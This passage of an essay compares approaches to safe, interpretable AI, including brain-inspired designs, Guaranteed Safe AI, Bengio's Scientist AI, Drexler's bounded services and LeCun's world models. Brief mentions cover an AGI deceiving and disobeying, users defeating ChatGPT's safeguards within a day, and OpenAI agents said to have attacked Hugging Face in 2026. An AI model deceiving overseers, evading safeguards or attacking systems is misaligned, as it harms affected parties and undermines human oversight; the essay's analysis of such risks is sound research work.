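| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and recorded activity | Simulation |
| Better cognitive architectures | Scale up existing models of how people reason under uncertainty | Simulation and assurance |
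| Training on brain data | Adjust AI systems so that their representations are closer to people's | Specification and robustness |
| The brain's loss functions | Work out what errors and rewards the brain learns from | Specification |
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Use them to study AI, and use AI methods to study brains | Assurance |

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of these ideas are "in embryonic form" and exist only in blog posts, white papers and short talks. The most developed is the sensory digital twin, which addresses a weakness in image models. A change too small for a person to notice can make a model label a chihuahua a microwave. Developers can train networks to resist such changes, but on one standard set of small images, the best of these networks needed about as much computation as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people.

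A twin of the visual system has a shared core, which processes the picture, and a separate set of weights for each neuron, which turns the core's output into that neuron's predicted response. Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies and found that accuracy followed a simple curve:

$$A = \sigma(a \log t + c)$$

Here $A$ is the share of the predictable variation that the model captures, $t$ is the recording time, $a$ and $c$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. They estimate that capturing 80% of the predictable variation would take 3 hours of recording in the first visual area of macaques, 8 hours in the same area of mice and 26 hours in macaque V4. If raising $A$ from 50% to 80% takes ten times as much recording, raising it from 80% to 94% takes ten times as much again.

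Those estimates make twins look feasible, but they don't show that twins would make AI safer. The tests mostly used natural pictures similar to the training pictures, which the paper describes as a best case. A twin could predict 80% of a neuron's responses to such pictures and still be fooled by the altered chihuahua. The useful test would be to build a twin, transfer what it has learned to an image model and attack both with altered images.

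Researchers have since made progress on several of the proposals. Cowley's team compressed its V4 models until people could work out what individual units did, which is close to the second step of the plan for sensory twins. The MICrONS map of mouse cortex combines wiring and activity data, both of which a detailed simulation needs. Language models that kept their similarity to brain activity did better on language tests than models trained to lose it, which makes training on brain data look more practical. But neither language skill nor a better account of V4 is a measure of safety.

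The evidence that neuroscience helps with interpretability is mixed. Mineault and colleagues count interpretability methods inspired by neuroscience among its existing contributions to AI safety. But Jonas and Kording found that two neuroscience methods, lesions and tuning curves, revealed little about a simple chip. The two proposals that rely on simulating a brain are further from use, since Mineault and colleagues expect detailed whole-brain simulation to take many years.

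### People as a standard for safety

All of this assumes that people are worth copying. Mineault and colleagues respond to the objection that people fight wars, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate. They reject copying a whole mind, even an exemplary one like Gandhi's, and propose copying only particular strengths, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. That is more sensible than copying everything, but it assumes that the strengths can be copied without the weaknesses. Loyalty to friends and hostility to outsiders, for example, might depend partly on the same circuits.

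In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that a useful AGI would need autonomy, creativity, drives of its own and lifelong learning, and that these same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. Anything it learned could also weaken the good behaviour it started with. He therefore proposes a lower standard, bounded alignment, under which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. We expect roughly the same of well-behaved people and trained animals.

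A standard that works for people may be too low for machines. Suppose one decision in 100,000 is seriously harmful. A person who makes 100 decisions a day would make a seriously harmful one about every three years, but a million copies of an AI deciding at the same rate would make 1,000 a day. The copies might also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas people's faults differ enough that they can often stop each other. Minai is probably right that nobody can guarantee perfect behaviour, but that is a reason to limit how much power a system has, even if its motives are human-like.

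### Moral status

A closer copy of the brain is also a stronger candidate for consciousness. Nearly everyone agrees that human brains have the features that produce consciousness, but scientists disagree about which features those are, so a design that copies more of the brain is more likely to include them. An accurate emulation would be conscious if consciousness depends only on how the brain processes information, but no program on an ordinary computer would be if it depends on living tissue. Developers can't currently rule out either view.

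A conscious system that could suffer would have moral status, meaning that its interests would count for their own sake. Many of the things that make software easy to study would then raise ethical problems. Investigators with full access to an emulated person could silence parts of her brain, run a thousand copies of her through a frightening test and delete them afterwards. Bostrom considered using such powers to control emulations and conceded that the result sounded like a prison camp. He suggested using only volunteers, giving them comfortable surroundings and storing any that people shut down so they could run again later.

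Safeguards like these would take time and computing power that a developer racing competitors might not want to give up. They would also limit the tests that show whether a system is safe. Two copies with different memories might count as two individuals, and restoring one to an earlier state might amount to ending a life. Developers could avoid the dilemma by not building systems that might be conscious, but they would need to know which designs those are.

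The social drives that Jilk and colleagues proposed make the problem harder. Marblestone cites research on a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that responds to isolation. It creates an unpleasant state, similar to loneliness, that makes the mouse seek company. A designer who copied that circuit to make an AI care about people might also create something that suffers whenever it is alone. Nobody yet knows whether an AI could care about people without feeling lonely in this way.

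## Other routes to general intelligence and how readable they are

Avoiding brain-like designs would make AI easier to understand only if some other route to general intelligence is more readable. 1a3orn doubts that one exists. 1a3orn's 2023 post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, which warned about spiking and analogue designs, also argues that any generally intelligent system will probably be a mass of simple connected units. On this view, such a system would be hard to read because it had learned so much.

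### Whether a readable alternative exists

The argument for connected units is historical. Animals that evolved intelligence separately all did it by packing in more neurons. Engineers spent decades writing specialised programs for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, and then fairly simple neural networks overtook those programs within a few years. 1a3orn accepts that this isn't proof, but thinks anyone who disagrees should be able to say what their own theory predicts.

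The evidence from animals that general intelligence must be hard to understand is weaker than it seems. Evolution makes small changes without foresight, so it would favour designs that work without anyone understanding them, whereas engineers can plan. A computer is also made of simple, similar units (its transistors), and people can still read the programs that run on it. The engineering record is stronger evidence. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing it down as logical rules, did not come close to general intelligence after decades of work.

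1a3orn also argues that a system's subject matter can make it hard to interpret. If a completely different kind of system were trained on all human text and predicted it as well as GPT-4 does, it would have to represent everything people write about, including things that don't exist and things that couldn't. 1a3orn predicts "with high confidence" that this system would also be very hard to interpret at first.

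That prediction is probably right, and von Neumann's doubts about defining visual analogy support it. But 1a3orn's further claim, that the difficulty has almost nothing to do with deep learning, is too strong. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers needed much smaller circuits than ordinary models of similar ability. The subject matter sets a minimum on how much there is to explain, and a poor design can add a lot more.

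Critics of the post have made two main replies. One is that people who work on interpretability already assume a more legible version of the network exists. If researchers can explain what a network does, they could in principle write the explanation as a program and run that instead. Such a program might be a chatbot made of clear, well-labelled code, with a list of facts that includes "penguins live in Antarctica". Anyone who changed "Antarctica" to "Canada" could predict that penguins would start appearing in the chatbot's poems about Canada.

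A network may have a legible version that nobody could find without training the network first. If a network's units replace negative values with zero, an engineer could rewrite it as a decision tree that gives exactly the same answers. But each unit can be on or off, so even 20 units allow up to $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million, and the tree might need a branch for each. Nobody would discover such a tree by hand or be able to read it afterwards. Clear labels can mislead too, because an entry called "harm" may not match what people mean by the word.

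The other reply is that people could choose a method that works less well if it were much safer. This makes sense for any job that doesn't need general intelligence. For other jobs, it depends on nearly everyone keeping to an agreement to use the safer method, since a firm that broke it would have the more capable system.

A compromise is to leave a system's knowledge unreadable but write its goals, or the rules it must obey, so that people can check them. Several of the routes below rely on some version of this.

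### Neuro-symbolic systems and synthesised programs

Neuro-symbolic AI combines a neural network with explicit symbols, such as logical rules or a search procedure. One example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Ordinary code built a tree of possible moves and replies, while neural networks suggested which moves to try and estimated who was winning. An investigator could read the whole tree and see that AlphaGo preferred one move because it led to positions rated 0.7 rather than 0.6. But the investigator couldn't learn from the tree why a position was rated 0.7, because a network produced that number.

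Other neuro-symbolic systems have the same division. A language model that passes arithmetic to a calculator leaves a readable record of the calculator's inputs and results, but not of what led the model to use it. Hybrids that include a large language model can be very general, but most of that generality comes from the language model. Systems that rely mostly on their symbolic part have mainly succeeded in narrow fields such as board games and mathematics.

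Program synthesis aims to run ordinary code instead of a neural network. Developers can train a network to do a task, work out the algorithm it has learned and rewrite that algorithm as code, or they can have an AI system write the code directly. A short program does well on at least four of the five checks: people can replay it, it has few parts, it doesn't change by itself, and a programmer can predict what an edit will do.

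*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that this method also reduces capability, since an AI system can probably turn only some of its knowledge into code that anyone can verify. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket could usually write a program to do it, but she couldn't write down how she recognises her mother. Synthesis is therefore likely to fail on the knowledge that is hardest to interpret, such as how to recognise a face or a threatening tone of voice, and a general-purpose system would need a great deal of that knowledge.

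### AI held to a world model and a proof

Another approach leaves the AI opaque and demands proof that what it does is acceptable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such methods with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
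- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

They argue that testing is not enough for dangerous systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

A thermostat shows what a proof adds and what it leaves out. Let $e$ be the number of degrees by which a room differs from its target temperature. The world model says that the heating and cooling system changes this error at each step according to

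$$e_{\text{next}} = e - ke$$

where $k$ is a setting. The specification says that the error must never grow. A huge neural network searches for a setting and returns $k = 0.7$. The verifier substitutes this into the equation and gets $e_{\text{next}} = 0.3e$, so an error of 10 degrees falls to 3 and then to 0.9. The same line of algebra covers every possible starting temperature, which no number of tests could do.

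The proof doesn't explain why the network chose 0.7. Any setting from 0 to 2 would have passed, and the network might have picked this one to save energy, because the number appeared in a textbook, or for a reason its developers wouldn't like. The main attraction of the approach is that the certificate is just as good even if nobody understands the network's internal search. But the certificate doesn't cover properties missing from the specification, such as how much electricity the system uses.

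The proof also covers only the room in the world model. If the real equipment were three times as powerful as the model assumed, the error would follow $e_{\text{next}} = e - 2.1e = -1.1e$. The room would swing from 10 degrees too hot to 11 too cold and then 12.1 too hot, even though the algebra in the proof was correct. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for such mistakes by estimating how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, the specification holds in reality with probability at least $(1 - \epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

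#### Where the opacity goes

The world model has to be trustworthy, so ideally people should be able to read it. Engineers already write readable models for aircraft controllers, but people are much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues think it "dubious" to assume that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to an AGI. They suggest that the model instead allow for many possible behaviours without predicting which will happen. A self-driving car, for example, wouldn't need to know whether a pedestrian will step into the road if the verifier could show that the car would stop in time either way. But the more behaviours the model allows, the more cautious the car has to be, and the model for a system that advised governments would have to allow for almost anything.

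Specifications have a similar problem. Developers can define "never collide with anything" fairly precisely, but not "never give harmful advice". They could train a neural network to recognise harm and use it inside the specification, but then the rule meant to control the AI would itself contain an unreadable part.

The verifier is the most readable component. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people don't have to understand the AI or even the proof. The approach therefore also works with any design, including a brain-like one. If the verifier checked each output separately, its checks would still work after the system had learned something new overnight, whereas a proof about the system's own weights would no longer apply once they changed.

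#### Progress since 2024

The clearest demonstration so far is AlphaProof Code, which Google DeepMind announced on 10 November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, people and AI agents together proved that the compiled code for the Signal messaging app's encryption matched its specification. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of proof for the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million on whether each machine instruction did what it should. They used Lean, a language in which a separate program checks every step.

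Libnanews' *Signal* describes the limits of this result. Nobody needed to explain how the agents found the 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specification and machine description on which it rests. That is one line to trust for every 250 lines of proof, which leaves far less to check, but 26,000 lines could still contain an unnoticed mistake. The proof also treats the lowest-level encryption components as assumptions and doesn't cover every phone or every version of the app. As a check, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and both versions violated the required properties.

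In *Cyber Defence*, Metz makes the same point about software in general. Someone has to write down how an application should behave before an AI can verify it, and designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people start using it.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the approach most heavily, through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its early applications were narrow. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes two of the nine teams, which worked on business processes and on coordinating devices such as electric cars and home batteries in the power grid.

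The programme originally planned to develop specialised AI that could use its verification tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it dropped this part in 2025 because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the skills anyway. By May 2026, according to *Safeguarded AI* by Ammann, who was then directing the programme, it had moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and its applications would start with cybersecurity. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely.

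Guaranteed Safe AI has therefore become a way to check the work of systems like today's rather than replace them. Verified software and controllers are useful, but no one has verified a general-purpose assistant against a readable model of the society it works in. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as verification grows, so people would most need to read those.

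### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a system that explains and predicts without trying to achieve anything. Bengio et al. (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI and divide it into two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available observations and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses all the theories to answer questions. If $D$ is the data, $T$ a theory, $X$ a question and $Y$ a possible answer, it estimates

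$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Suppose a company asks whether a new chemical would poison a river. A theory with a 90% probability puts the risk at 1%, and a rival with a 10% probability puts it at 50%. The combined risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059$$

or about 6%. A system that used only its favourite theory would have answered 1%. Scientist AI could therefore act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating how dangerous each proposed action was and blocking those above a limit.

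Some features of the design should help investigators. People could read the theories and questions, which are logical statements in ordinary or formal language. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, which should make its answers easier to repeat and test. But there could be an enormous number of theories, and calculating their probabilities exactly is usually impossible, so a large neural network would have to estimate them. An investigator could read a theory and still not know why the network gave it a 90% probability. *AI and World Models* (2026) adds that Bengio hasn't said exactly how much of the world the model should cover, and it may have to include people's thoughts and social lives.

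LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, relies mainly on a different argument for safety, based on what training rewards. Its July 2026 press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, summarises the argument. Training never rewards the system for the consequences of its predictions, so the system has no incentive to manipulate anyone. Developers also teach it to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain human writing without adopting the writer's goals. Separate, auditable code carries out any actions, such as searches. To cause serious harm, the system would have to coordinate lies across many answers, and nothing in training would push it to do so. LawZero's researchers conclude that, under certain conditions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

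If this is right, people could trust the predictor without being able to read it, much as the verifier lets people trust a proof they haven't read. The weak point is that a real network, trained for a limited time on messy data, might not meet the conditions. Checking whether it does would probably take interpretability research or a lot of testing. Scientist AI is also partly brain-like, since *AI and World Models* describes Bayesian world models as following animal and human cognition.

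Nobody has yet shown that Scientist AI has general ability, but Canada has committed C$150 million and Germany €100 million to the project, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

### Many bounded services instead of one agent

Drexler, who criticised the assumption that advanced AI must resemble an animal, proposed in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that general intelligence could come from a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task and then stops. Some of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do almost anything without containing a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

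A city that wanted a bridge might use one AI service to propose designs, another to calculate the loads and a third to estimate the cost, and then let its engineers choose. Investigators could read everything that passed between the services. They could also replace a service they distrusted, or give the same job to a competing service and compare the answers. If each service were a small network trained for one job, it would contain less to explain.

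AI has so far developed in almost the opposite way. Developers found that one model trained on a huge range of text was better at most tasks than many specialised models, and they now often run many copies of it, each with its own instructions. These copies resemble a collection of services, but each contains everything the general model has learned, so explaining one that only estimates costs could be as hard as explaining the whole model.

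Firms also have a reason to remove the points where people can inspect the work. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each of six steps, a job that the services could finish in five minutes takes more than an hour. Once the services pass work directly to each other, the collection starts to act like an agent. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted together even though the work was divided among many of them. Bounded services help people see what a system is doing only if something enforces the boundaries.

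### LeCun's predictive world models

LeCun's alternative to language models is a system that learns how the world works mainly by watching it. He set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. At its centre is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder, $E$, turns the present scene, $x$, into a list of numbers, and a predictor, $P$, tries to work out the list for the next scene, $y$, given an action, $a$. Training reduces

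$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

The encoder could make this error zero by turning every scene into the same list, so training needs an extra rule to prevent that. Predicting lists instead of pictures lets the system ignore details nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

To plan, the system imagines the results of different actions and chooses those with the lowest cost. Part of the cost is fixed by design, and another part learns to predict future costs. LeCun likens several components to parts of the brain, for example the fixed cost to the amygdala. The division between fixed and learned parts also resembles Byrnes's picture of a learned world-model controlled by innate drives.

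People could read the fixed part of the cost and the expected cost of each plan. The predictions would be harder to read than those of a model that predicted pictures. Anybody can look at a robot's predicted picture of a cup falling off a table, but a JEPA predicts an unlabelled list of numbers, and a 50-step plan would be a series of 50 such lists. This is another form of latent reasoning, and it would do badly on the wording check unless researchers trained a second network to turn the lists back into pictures.

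The evidence of general ability is limited. In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. The model could then control robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is a good result for so little robot data, but far from general intelligence. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers, so this route would change what the network predicts more than what investigators have to study.

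### Whole brain emulation

A working emulation of a human brain would have general ability almost by definition, because it would do what a person's brain does. No such emulation exists, and the largest adult brain that researchers have mapped completely and turned into a working model is still the fruit fly's. That model has predicted only a few behaviours. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

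The MICrONS map of mouse cortex covers one cubic millimetre, and a human brain is more than a million times larger. As with the roundworm, a complete wiring diagram would leave out much of what an emulation would need, including the strength of each connection and how the connections change with experience. Faster microscopes and AI tools for tracing neurons are making these maps cheaper, but as of late 2026 nobody appears close to emulating even a whole mouse brain.

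An emulation would pass the access check, and investigators could also ask it what it was thinking and use human psychology to predict its answers. But it would probably do badly on size and durability, because its builders would have copied billions of neurons without knowing what most of them did, and its connections would have to keep changing for it to form new memories. It would put its reasoning into words only when it spoke or wrote.

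### Comparing the routes

No route in the table below combines high readability with demonstrated general ability. The most readable parts are short programs, specifications and proof checkers, but they depend on something less readable to find the answers. The ratings are judgements because nobody has applied the five checks to all of these designs.

| Route | Readability | Where opacity remains | General ability shown by late 2026 |
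|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthesised programs | High | In the system that wrote them | Narrow tasks |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | High for the checker, low for the AI it checks | In the AI and in any realistic model of people | None of its own; verified software and controllers |
| Neuro-symbolic systems | Medium | In the networks that make suggestions and judgements | Broad only with a large language model inside |
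| Scientist AI | Medium by design, but untested | In the network that estimates probabilities | None yet |
| Drexler's services | Medium if people can read the messages between services | Inside each service and in how they interact | Broad only when the services share a general model |
| Ordinary language models | Low to medium | In the weights and unwritten reasoning | The broadest so far |
| LeCun's world models | Low to medium | In the learned lists of numbers | Video prediction and simple robot tasks |
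| Whole brain emulation | Low, despite complete access | In nearly everything copied from the brain | None; no human emulation exists |
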